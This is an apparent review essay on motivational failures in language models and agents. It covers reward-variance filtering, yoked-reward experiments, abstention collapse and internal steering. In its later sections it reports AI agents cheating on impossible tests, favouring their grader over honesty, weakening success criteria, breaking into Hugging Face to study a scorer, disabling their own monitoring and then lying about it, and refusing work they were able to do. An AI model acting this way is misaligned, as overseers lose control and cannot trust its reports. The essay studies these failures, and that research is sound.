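Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the original policy and a bonus for entropy, both of which stay active when the rewards are equal. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAGEN-2* that when rewards hardly differ, these terms dominate and the model's reasoning drifts towards templates that don't depend on the problem. They call this *template collapse*.

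Entropy cannot reveal it, because entropy measures only how much the reasoning varies when the model sees the same input again. Wang and colleagues divide the total variety of the reasoning Z into two parts, where X is the input:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The mutual information I(X; Z) measures how much the reasoning Z depends on the input X, and the remaining entropy H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning still varies for a given input. Suppose an agent faces four equally common puzzles and has four lines of reasoning. If it uses a different line for each puzzle, the mutual information is 2 bits and the remaining entropy is 0. If it picks a line at random whatever the puzzle, the mutual information is 0 and the remaining entropy is 2 bits, so this second agent would look healthier if we measured only the remaining entropy.

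Wang and colleagues estimated mutual information during training by calculating how likely the model would be to write each piece of reasoning in response to each prompt in the batch. If reasoning is no more likely in response to its own prompt than to the others, it has become a template. They trained language models, mostly one with about 3 billion parameters, on puzzles, navigation, mathematics and other tasks. Mutual information fell before performance did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, mutual information had a correlation of up to 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy.

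The proposed remedy, *SNR-Aware Filtering*, ranks prompts by how much their rewards vary between attempts, keeps the top ones until they account for, say, 90% of the total variance, and updates the model only on those. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's best success rates with PPO.

| Task | Without filtering | With filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 12.9% | 28.9% |
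| FrozenLake, navigation on slippery ice | 67.0% | 77.9% |
| MetaMathQA, mathematics problems | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| Countdown, an arithmetic game | 97.9% | 97.9% |

The average gain is 6.9 points, but its size is uncertain. Other comparisons with the same model on Sokoban range from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of about 20, depending on the algorithm and settings. With GRPO, filtering made the model worse at FrozenLake.

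Wang and colleagues tested the proposed cause more directly, and their results support it. They trained separate models on prompts from each quarter of the range of reward variance. The model trained on the highest quarter solved 21.1% of Sokoban puzzles, and its reasoning depended most on the input. The models trained on the two lowest quarters each solved about 11%.

Mutual information is less closely linked to success than the theory suggests, because a model can improve while its written reasoning depends less on the problem. Another kind of filtering, which kept every prompt but only its best and worst attempts, raised success on Sokoban from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the measure of mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

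Template collapse makes an agent's reasoning repetitive across problems, though the wording may vary. If the agent's actions follow the templates, its behaviour also becomes erratic, because it no longer depends on what the options are worth in each situation. Template collapse is somewhat like the fallback on reflexes that Dorfman and Gershman describe, but it doesn't require an estimate of control. It requires only weak reward differences and training terms that do not depend on the input.

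Whether the remedy works also depends on how much control the agent has over the outcome. In FrozenLake, filtering lost its advantage when Wang and colleagues made the environment 80 to 100% random. Rewards still varied between attempts, but mostly because of luck, so high variance was no longer a sign that the model could learn from a prompt.

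## Experiments on language models whose effort cannot earn reward

In the slipperiest version of FrozenLake, a model's choices hardly affected whether it succeeded. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz gave one copy of a language model rewards that did not depend on its answers at all. This is the closest machine version of the yoked experiment on dogs. Other researchers have penalised models for wrong answers, altered their internal activity, or given them tasks they could not pass without cheating.

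### Two copies, one in control

Schulz trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to answer B and then A in a game where it answers A or B twice. Each pair of copies started from this trained model and played eight games per update for 64 updates. The copy with control earned a point 90% of the time for answering BA and 10% of the time for any other sequence. The yoked copy received the same points in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies lost 0.2 points whenever their first answer was B, to represent the effort of pressing the panel. Because the copies were identical at the start, Church's objection that yoked animals differ from their partners does not apply.

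The table shows how often the copies in the first eight pairs gave two of the four possible sequences, out of 4,096 games for each kind of copy.

| Copy | BA, the rewarded sequence | AA, which avoids the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| With control | 4,039 | 23 |
| Yoked | 634 | 2,369 |

The yoked copies drifted to an answer that avoided the penalty, but they were not inert, because they had no better option. They received about 0.89 points per game whatever they did, and starting with B reduced this to 0.69 through the 0.20 penalty. The drift does not require a belief about control either, because only the penalty made one sequence better than another on average.

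To test for later helplessness, Schulz kept only the copies' weights and trained them on a new version of the game with different answer letters. Each copy trained separately on each of the four possible sequences, and Schulz measured the average rise in its expected score across several checks during 32 updates. The copies with control gained 4.02 points more than their yoked twins, on a scale where 100 points equal one full reward, and did better in all eight pairs. On two of the sequences, the copies with control started behind but were about 10 and 12 percentage points ahead after four updates. Both kinds of copy had reached the same level by 16 updates, so control affected how fast they learned but not their final performance.

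The effect also appeared with eight newly trained starting models (3.02 points) and with four starting models of the larger Qwen3-1.7B (3.90 points).

### A benefit of control or damage without it

A gap between twins could mean that having control helped one or that lacking it harmed the other. Schulz therefore added reference copies that received no reward training, only the updates on a second game that all copies shared. These results come from one new pair for each of the eight new starting models.

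| Comparison | Difference in gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With control, minus yoked | 3.24 points | 2.38 to 4.09 |
| With control, minus reference | 3.81 points | 3.29 to 4.34 |
| Yoked, minus reference | 0.56 points | −0.22 to 1.50 |

The yoked copies learned about as fast as the reference copies, so lacking control did little if any damage, and most of the gap is a benefit of control. In the dogs, by contrast, lacking control did damage and having it brought no clear benefit. The yoked copies reproduced the dogs' reduced pressing but not their later helplessness.

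Practice could explain much of the benefit. The copies with control had answered BA almost every time, while their twins had practised other answers. Schulz trained another set of copies, without the rewards, on the answers the copies with control had given. These copies gained 3.35 points more than the reference copies, or 88% of the benefit.

A second experiment removed this difference. Schulz wrote the answers in advance for 16 pairs of copies, so both copies in a pair trained on identical answers in the same order. Each update contained eight games, two of which had the answer BA. One copy received rewards for those two games, and the other for two games that Schulz picked without regard to the answers. No answer carried a penalty. The copies then learned a different task from examples of the correct sequence, which had three answers with three options each.

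The copies whose rewards depended on their answers again learned faster in all 16 pairs. Over the first eight updates, their probability of giving the correct sequence rose by 8.67 percentage points more than the other copies' did (95% confidence interval 7.71 to 9.45). They also started 2.92 points higher. The 8.67-point figure excludes this initial difference, but a higher start could still affect how quickly the probability rises.

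This experiment shows that the link between answers and rewards matters even when practice is the same. It compared only the two kinds of copy, so the evidence for a benefit rather than damage comes from the first experiment. The difference may come from consistency rather than control itself. Rewards that follow one rule push the weights in one direction throughout training, while randomly placed rewards push them in changing directions. The copies that only repeated their partners' answers had no rewards to control, yet consistent training gave them most of the benefit. Schulz leaves this question open.

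Before the new task, the advantage was largely invisible in the copies' answers. Schulz could still predict it from a linear approximation of each copy, made up of its starting answers and a matrix of how those answers would respond to small weight changes. When both twins' approximations used the matrix of their common starting model, the predicted advantage almost disappeared. Two models with equal test scores could therefore need different amounts of training to correct a fault. Schulz suggests that training with a grader whose scores are partly random might make a model slower to learn later. Nobody has tested this when training a large model.

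The experiments trained small models on button games for 64 updates, changing only part of their weights. The models already knew the rewarded sequence. The results are evidence about plasticity in such models, but they do not show that a large model with a long history of useless effort would keep trying.

### Learning not to answer

Penalties for mistakes can make a model passive where lack of control did not. Developers who want a model to stop inventing facts may give it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability q of being correct, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, so it should answer when:

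q > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with λ = 4 it is 80%. A model that declines questions below the threshold is choosing correctly. It is inert only if it also declines questions it would probably answer correctly.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can produce this inertness. Suppose λ is 4 and a model answers half of its questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Answering an easy question then earns 0.75 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which averages 0.375 points per question. But if training mainly adjusts a general tendency to answer, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, and the model answers fewer questions of both kinds. Its average score rises from −1.125 towards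 0, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

The usual penalty for moving away from the original model fails to bring this model back, because the effects of the penalty and the rewards are both multiplied by P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. This factor is 0.25 when P is 50% but about 0.01 when P is 1%, so once the model almost never answers, neither the penalty nor the rewards change it much.

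Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. They tracked 500 questions that the model could answer well and had not trained on. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from nearly 100% to below 1% in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still correct 94 to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In a control run, they removed only the effect of rewards for the hard questions, and the model kept answering, so the penalties for hard questions had caused it to stop answering easy ones.

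This spread resembles the way a dog's passivity carries over from the harness to the box. Like the pessimist's refusal to fight the robber, the silence also sustains itself, because a model that rarely answers rarely earns the reward for a correct answer. But the theory of Che and colleagues requires only a tendency to answer that many questions share, not a belief about control.

The passivity is not always permanent. In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps and stayed passive for about 6,000 more, but then recovered. Its median probability of answering reached about 100%, but the average was 65%, so it still left some questions unanswered. The smaller model had not recovered after 8,000 steps.

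*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports a similar result for school mathematics. Before training, the model was correct on 70% of the problems it answered, so answering everything would lose reward on average if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeded about 2.3. At a penalty of about 2.9, the model still answered 94% of problems because its accuracy rose above the required 75% within 40 steps. At about 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% and 80% in two runs, and it stopped answering even problems it had always solved. The outcome depends on whether the model's skill improves before it stops answering.

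Some training methods weaken the penalty instead. GRPO, for example, divides by the group's standard deviation, so if one of eight attempts gives a wrong answer and the other seven decline, the wrong answer gets a score of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues show that, when answers are this rare, the model learns as if the penalty were 1. It then tends towards answering whenever it has more than a 50% chance of success, even if the intended threshold is 90%.

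Researchers have proposed at least two ways to avoid these errors. *TIAR* (2026) varies the reward for declining, from 1 when all attempts at a question fail to −1 when all succeed, so the model loses points for declining an easy question. Che and colleagues instead make the model answer every question during training and estimate its confidence. Developers can then withhold low-confidence answers when people use the model. With this method, the small model was confident enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

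These experiments show that heavy penalties can make a capable model stop answering, but not that they usually do. Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose points. They also restricted the model's first word to a choice between answering and declining, so freely worded refusals remain untested. Che and colleagues point to other training studies that reduced invented answers without causing runaway refusal, but those studies used a penalty of 1, and their questions may have been easy enough that answering gained points on average.

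### Refusal in a long conversation

In *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, Lee (2025) proposes the term "learned incapacity" for when a model withholds an ability it has. In one 86-turn conversation, a model analysed outside companies and fictional organisations but repeatedly said it could not analyse its own provider or its policies. Lee compares this with learned helplessness and suggests that training with human feedback may have taught the model to avoid such subjects.

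The conversation shows selective refusal, but the comparison with helplessness is weak. A yoked dog cannot affect its shocks, but if training rewards a model for refusing certain requests, the model has learned a behavior that earns reward. Hidden instructions from the provider or a lack of internal information could also explain the refusals. Lee's mathematical description does not separate these causes. It makes refusal more likely as "alignment pressure" exceeds "competence", but Lee infers both quantities from the conversation they are meant to describe.

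Lee does not claim to have found a cause or that other models behave this way. Testing the cause would require comparing copies of one model with and without the relevant training, and showing that both could still do the task. Che and colleagues did both, so their result is more convincing.

### Altering value from the inside

Models that decline to answer have received penalties, so their behaviour may still reflect the value of answering. Researchers can also leave the rewards unchanged and alter the internal activity that influences choice. *Reward valuation in large language models* (Honarmand, Mahdipour Aghabagher and Schrimpf, 2026) applies this approach to anhedonia. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) cite it in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* as a case where an internal intervention changed a model's choices but left its skills intact.

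An agent that can no longer do a task will also stop earning rewards from it, so it matters whether the model's skills are intact. Even if they are, the model could be less sensitive to reward, weigh effort more heavily or choose less precisely. An effort task like that of Treadway and colleagues could help distinguish between these explanations.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two kinds of neurons that such an intervention might target: "value neurons", which track expected reward, and "dopamine neurons", named by analogy with the brain, which track prediction errors. Setting the top 20% of value neurons to zero disturbed the activity of dopamine neurons in later layers much more than silencing a random 20% did. This fits the equation for prediction errors, but it does not show that the model would then work less hard.

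In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) changed language models' choices by making their internal activity more positive or negative in valence, which is how good or bad a state is. They recorded a model's activity while it processed short passages about states such as contentment and dread, then subtracted the average for the negative passages from the average for the positive ones. They used a technique called *steering*, which adds the resulting pattern to the model's activity to push it towards the positive side, or subtracts the pattern to push it towards the negative side.

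In the main experiment, a model wrote six passages about each of two places with meaningless names. Berg and Kaiser steered it during the passages about one place, switched the steering off, and asked it to choose which place to continue with. Models more often chose a place they had written about under positive steering. This could have happened only because the steering made their descriptions more cheerful.

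To rule that out, Berg and Kaiser had models write the passages without steering, then steered them only while they reread one place's passages. The visible text was identical in every condition, but the models' internal records of it differed. The steering still changed the choice in five of seven models, and stronger steering had a larger effect. Random patterns of the same strength had much smaller effects. When Berg and Kaiser combined this question with one about which place to avoid, positive and negative steering had a larger effect than the strongest of 24 random patterns in all seven models. Most models could still repeat the passages accurately, so the steering had not simply erased what they remembered.

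The result shows that a language model's preferences can change without any visible change in its history. In reinforcement learning terms, the steering acts like a change in the learned value of one option. This is not anhedonia, because the model had to choose one of the two places and neither required effort. Steering changed the model's choice about as much when the passages described visits by a person called Maya, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.08 in three models, so the value did not depend on the model's own experience.

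Berg and Kaiser also examined four training stages of one model, OLMo-2-32B. The effect was close to zero after initial training on text and grew mostly during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The valence pattern was already present after initial training and hardly changed. Later training therefore seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices.

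A final experiment gave OLMo-2-32B tools to apply or remove steering without telling it what the steering did. The model used the removal tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 21% under weaker negative steering, 4 to 5% under positive steering and 7% under random patterns. It rarely used the tool for applying steering. It applied positive steering to itself in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had experienced no steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

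The model acted to end a negative state, which is the opposite of helplessness. There was no sign that it also sought a positive state for its own sake. But unlike in the experiment with places, the steering was usually still on when the model decided whether to remove it. So negative steering could have made the model more likely to write that something was wrong, and therefore to call a tool with "reset" in its name. Berg and Kaiser stress that none of these results shows whether a model experiences anything.

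In an experiment that bears more directly on useless effort, Black and Bloom (2026) gave two models tools for steering themselves towards states such as calm or focus. The models did not ordinarily use the tools during tasks, but sometimes did when a simulated user kept rejecting their work. Repeated failure can thus lead a model to try changing its own state instead of giving up.

### Tasks that no honest attempt can pass

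The three-option model predicts that an agent with no chance of succeeding at its task will pursue the score if doing so takes little effort. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created this situation for models that write software. The researchers altered the automatic tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. The models could read and edit the tests, and the researchers told them to follow the instructions. A model could therefore pass only by breaking the rules.

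GPT-5, then a leading model, cheated to pass 76% of one set of impossible tasks based on large software projects, but only 2.9% of a set based on short, self-contained problems. It cheated on 54% of the tasks in another version of the large-project set, in which two tests contradicted each other. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

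These rates depended heavily on the instructions. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% when the researchers told it to stop and report a faulty test. For o3, another OpenAI model, the rate fell from above 85% to 33%. Some of the cheating under the loosest instructions may have been a poor attempt to obey them, since they asked for a program that followed the specification and also passed every test.

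Zhong and colleagues also let models end an attempt by reporting that the task needed a person's attention. On the large-project tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, though it helped much less for Claude Opus 4.1. In the three-option model, reporting resembles idling but has a higher value, because it is an acceptable response to an impossible task. Some models may therefore pursue the score because they have no approved way to stop.

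The experiment does not establish that hopelessness causes cheating, because it did not compare the same model on similar tasks that it believed it could and could not do. In the closest comparison, letting models try again after seeing which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. Repeated failure may have weakened their belief in success, but the models also had more attempts and more information, either of which could explain the increase.

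Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) proposes that models develop internal machinery that imitates aspects of human psychology, such as emotions. Berg and Kaiser identify the model studied as Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to a summary on OpenAI's community forum, the paper covers 171 emotion concepts, and directly steering the model's internal state towards "desperate" made it more likely to cheat on impossible programming tasks.

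Because the researchers changed the activity of the desperation representation themselves, the result is evidence that this representation can cause cheating, but not that the model felt desperate. Its effect in an ordinary attempt depends on how strongly the task activates it. The effect is also unlike depression, since most models of lost motivation predict less effort after failure, while this intervention led to more effort directed at cheating.

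Cheating has not disappeared in newer models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation. Using one standard setup, METR detected a higher cheating rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested that way. Rates from different sets of tasks are not comparable, so this result does not show how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave on the impossible tasks.

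### Models that side with their grader

As Meinke's distinction implies, a model can cheat without being reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what is rewarded by the grader, the process that scores its work.

Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described what graders and users prefer. Telling the model this directly would be a poor test, because the model may recognise the test and answer accordingly. The documents for one copy claimed that the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred another, and the documents for the other copy reversed these preferences. If both copies write in the style that their documents say the grader prefers, the model's belief about the grader affects its style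 more than its belief about users.

Giving the grader and the users opposite preferences is essential. In early trials, the researchers changed only one party's preference, and models assumed that the others agreed. A model that wanted to please users might then follow the grader's preference because it assumed users shared it. To check the improved method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

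They then studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved at different points in one training run and had no safety training. In one test, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
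| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that finishing is rewarded multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and 68 in the late one. Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that finishing was rewarded. It was therefore already dishonest by default in this test, and the belief that honesty was rewarded made it mostly honest.

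Results for programming style were similar. Across 14 sets of tasks, the late versions followed the grader's preferences more than the early ones did, on average. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership. Training therefore made the models more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to any preference they had read about. In a different model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

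The evidence is strong for these versions and tasks, but it doesn't cover all language models. The researchers mainly tested programming, where graders are especially prominent, and the trend differed between sets of tasks. The documents may also have differed in ways that made one party more persuasive.

The o3 versions also had an intact reward signal that depended on what they did, yet their reward-seeking grew, so degraded value signals are not necessary for it. No experiment here has reduced a language model's belief that honest work can succeed, held everything else constant, and measured whether it then directs its effort at the grader instead. Such an experiment would directly test the three-option model's prediction.

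Internal measurements suggest that observing behaviour alone can miss some reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Fable 5 away from its representation of the grader during training, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so part of its success in training had depended on keeping track of the grader.

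## Agents in use that gave up, became erratic or pursued the score

Agents doing real work have also stopped too early, become confused or repetitive, and worked on their scores instead of their tasks. These failures show that such behaviour occurs outside experiments, but they are weaker evidence of its causes because nobody ran a second agent under the same conditions with one thing changed.

### Research agents that gave up

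*AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of giving up. It describes Agon, a system of language-model agents that develop ideas, run experiments and write papers on a topic supplied by a person. During experiments, one agent acts as the scientist, others write and run the code, and an auditor checks the results. A dispatcher, which is also a language model, decides what happens next. In three months the system went through thousands of these rounds in more than ten fields.

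Sun and colleagues list 22 kinds of failure and attribute six of them to a lack of motivation. In one of the six, which they call premature abandonment, the agent gets a negative result from a first experiment and concludes that the idea can't work. A human researcher would first suspect a mistake in the code, because first experiments almost never work.

That explanation is more about a mistaken belief than a lack of motivation. Suppose half of all ideas are good, a good idea works on the first try only 20% of the time because of bugs, and a bad idea never works. One failure should then lower the chance that an idea is good from 50% to 44%. An agent that assumes good ideas work on the first try 95% of the time would lower it to 5% and abandon the idea. Telling this agent how often first attempts fail should be enough to make it try again, but would not help an agent that cared too little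 about success.

Sun and colleagues lost a night of computing time when Agon's dispatcher stopped to wait for a human decision it did not need. They call this learned helplessness, and think the dispatcher had come to treat further work as futile after other agents repeatedly abandoned their attempts. But Agon's design also requires the dispatcher to ask the user when an agent fails repeatedly, so it may have applied that rule too readily. The dispatcher has also run for a month without human intervention, so it does not usually stop like this.

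Agents also gave up in a less obvious way, declaring the project ready to write up after several failures even though key experiments were unfinished and the results missed their targets. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a disguised wish to stop experimenting. Another possible explanation, based on the three-option model, is that drafting a paper becomes relatively more attractive as the agent's confidence in the experiment falls, because it can write a draft whether or not the experiment works. The agent would then keep working even though it had given up on the experiment.

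Agon's agents also made the opposite mistake of keeping the same algorithm and settings round after round when results were mediocre, until a person repeatedly ordered them to try something else. A belief that their actions had little effect on results could produce both mistakes, but Sun and colleagues did not measure what the agents expected.

They also do not count how often any of these failures happened. Their two summaries contradict each other about premature abandonment. One lists it as visible to the system and fixable by adding a critic, and the other lists it as invisible and not yet fixable.

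A more systematic study does not supply the missing rate. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of three language models doing simulated office tasks, such as analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. Four types of failure recurred:

- acting before checking the facts
- replacing a missing item with a plausible substitute
- being misled by irrelevant data
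- breaking down under load, for example by repeating the same output

Giving up is not among them, and replacing a missing item is nearly the opposite, because the model continues when it should stop and report a problem. This does not show that giving up is rare in long projects, because each attempt ended after at most 20 steps, which left little room for failures to accumulate, and the models are much less capable than current ones.

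### Gemini's self-criticism and its play under threat

Between June and early August 2025, users of Google's chatbot Gemini reported that it repeatedly insulted itself while attempting a task, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*. PC Gamer reported that in one session Gemini repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times after failing to fix a bug. Engadget described a June case in which Gemini wrote that nobody could trust it any more and then deleted the code files it had created.

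On August 7 Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug". Google DeepMind said in a statement carried by Windows Central that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that the company had already released updates to address it. This is one of the few rates available for any of these failures, but it covers all uses of Gemini, so it does not measure how often repeated failure at a task led to a loop.

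A loop like this can occur without low mood. A language model chooses each token partly based on what it has just written, so one repetition can make the next more likely. If the chance of another repetition is always 99%, about 43% of loops will reach 86 repetitions, compared with about one in 8,000 if the chance is 90%. PC Gamer suggests that the wording imitates programmers' complaints about their own work. Imitation could also explain the deleted files, since deleting code is a plausible next step in a text whose writer has just called that code untrustworthy. The loops had very low entropy, but they were erratic in that the output no longer depended on what would help with the task.

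*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue in a long trial streamed publicly on Twitch. When the player's team of creatures was weak, the model's written reasoning kept returning to the need to heal the team or escape, which the report calls "agent panic". The reasoning also became noticeably worse, and for stretches of play the model stopped using its route-finding tool altogether. This happened often enough for viewers to recognise it.

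The pattern resembles what we would expect if agents fall back on reflexes when they doubt their control, as the theory proposes. But observers only noticed an association, and nobody measured the model's estimate of its control. Teams often weaken in the middle of a dungeon, where finding the way is hardest, so a difficult place could cause both the weak team and the poor reasoning. Google could test this by changing only the team's health at the same point in the game.

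The model also made serious mistakes when nothing threatened it. It spent many hours looking for tea to give to a thirsty guard, but the tea exists only in a later remake of the game. The agent kept written goals and summaries, and false statements in them could take a long time to remove. The technical report calls this "context poisoning". It could lead the model to let its whole team faint instead of trying to walk out, which returned the player to safety but cost half the player's money. This could be a reasonable choice for an agent working from a false note that there is no way out, even though it looks self-destructive.

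In a second run, the developer told the model to play as a newcomer and ignore what it knew about the game. It then avoided several of these mistakes, which suggests that they came from false information. The same model could also be very persistent despite repeated failure. It once spent four hours trying to leave a spot where the controls had trapped it before it got out. In the first run, it needed 17 attempts to collect two required items from one area.

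### Agents that studied their scorer

Some of Agon's agents improved their results by changing the standard. In one case, an error of five metres became acceptable. In another, an agent quietly weakened the definition of success, which raised the success rate from 0 to 100%. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a failure to notice the problem, but their account does not show whether the agents were aiming for a better score.

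The evidence about motive is stronger for an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, rather than stealing answers. Within hours of starting to cooperate, the agents could produce the required answers. But they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so learning about the scorer mattered more to them than getting more answers.

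The agents that first looked for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. This fits the three-option model, in which an agent that can't succeed at its task pursues the score. Their behavior also fits the definition of reward-seeking better than cheating on a programming test does, because they reasoned explicitly about how they would be scored.

However, the agents' motives were mixed. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, mentions that some agents joined to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain shared resources. Some ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer, which an agent that sought only its own reward would not do. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

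Nothing in these findings suggests that the agents' value signals had degraded. Agents with impossible tasks were right to expect that honest work would fail. The findings also don't establish that impossible tasks caused the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR analysed only those that had joined the group, so it could not compare agents with possible and impossible tasks. Most of the activity came from an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and that persistence may have mattered as much as the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, and it says these agents are often unreliable.

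The first explanation of an incident can also be wrong. Weeks before METR published its findings, The Decoder described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. METR had by then documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. It was urging companies to log such cases systematically and to investigate the most serious ones, including how training and working conditions had produced the agents' motives. Such a log would help show how often agents misbehave, as long as it also recorded how many agents ran without incident.

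Newer models do not necessarily respond to impossible tasks this way. OpenAI built a test based on the incident. It gives models difficult or impossible tasks and measures whether they overstep their limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Because the test is modelled on one known incident, it may not predict what GPT-6 Astra does in other situations.

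### Too much persistence

Unlike helpless agents, some of OpenAI's agents seem to have tried too hard. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and its staff used on a limited scale. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI paused access after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed. The blogger thezvi explains that OpenAI had trained the model not to give up, and that the model took this too far when it reached the limits of its test environment.

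The three-option model can represent over-persistence by giving too much weight to the reward for finishing. With a 10% chance of success, the healthy agent values the task at 0.1 × 10 − 3 = −2 points and drops it. If finishing counted for 50 points instead of 10, the task would be worth 2 points and the agent would continue. Penalties for breaking rules would also deter the agent less. Suppose that breaking a rule raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% and carries a 6-point penalty. The healthy agent's expected reward would rise by 4 points, less than the penalty, but the over-persistent agent's would rise by 20.

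In October 2026 OpenAI suggested that over-persistence might explain two further cases. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent, while making a repair, switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search as a reason to switch them off. Another agent, while moving a program, removed its monitoring so that the result would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not.

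OpenAI called this possibly "benign" over-persistence but said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. A misread instruction could therefore explain the first case without any unusual drive to finish, and persistence does not explain the false statement in the second.

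### Plainer explanations

Many of these failures may have little to do with motivation. A long task fills an agent's context, the text it can use when choosing what to do. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed within its limits for longer. This is better evidence of a cause than an incident alone, because OpenAI changed the model and its behaviour improved. Agon's agents had similar trouble. When writing papers, they sometimes read only the latest results and lost track of the original hypothesis.

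An agent can also appear helpless because of the text in its context. Inescapable shock changed the dogs themselves, and training changed the networks of Prasad's agents, but Agon's dispatcher may have stopped only because its context contained many notes about failure. If so, a fresh copy of the same model without those notes should keep working.

Training for short answers is another possible cause, since a model rewarded for finishing quickly may treat an early ending as a success. Finally, a model trained on human writing may produce discouraged language because such language often follows descriptions of repeated failure in that writing.

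These explanations predict different results when one thing changes:

| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes about failure fill the context | Give a fresh copy the same facts without the record of failed attempts | It resumes work |
| The agent expects first attempts to succeed | Tell it how often they fail | It tries again |
| Training favoured short answers | Give it long tasks with and without early failures | It stops at about the same point in both |
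| The agent imitates discouraged people | Ask it to write in a neutral style | The complaints disappear and it continues working |

An agent would be a much better candidate for a loss of motivation than any in these reports if it stopped only after failures, and still stopped when it had a clean context, accurate odds of success and a neutral style.

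## How well machine states match human ones

An agent that gave up only because of earlier failures would behave like a dog with learned helplessness, but this would not show that the same process caused both behaviours. Schulz and Scheuber divide the claim that a machine models a psychiatric process into three parts: the machine's history caused a change in it, only a process shared with people explains the change, and the change fits one theory of that process and not its rivals. For each part, they adapt a standard of evidence from psychiatry or a neighbouring field.

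### The standard for animal models

Researchers who study depression in animals face a similar problem, and most of them judge a model by criteria that Willner proposed in 1984. Van den Berg (2022), in *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder*, explains them using learned helplessness:

- *Predictive validity* means that treatments work in the model if they work in patients, and fail if they fail in patients. Learned helplessness does well here, because various antidepressants reverse it and the ineffective drugs that researchers tried did not.
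- *Face validity* means that the model resembles the disorder. Helpless animals have many symptoms like those of depressed people, but helplessness is also associated with other disorders.
- *Construct validity* means that the same theory explains both the animal's behaviour and the disorder.

Belzung and Lemoine (2011) refined this list in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*. Among other things, they distinguish between a model having the right cause, such as stress, and having the same mechanism as the human disorder.

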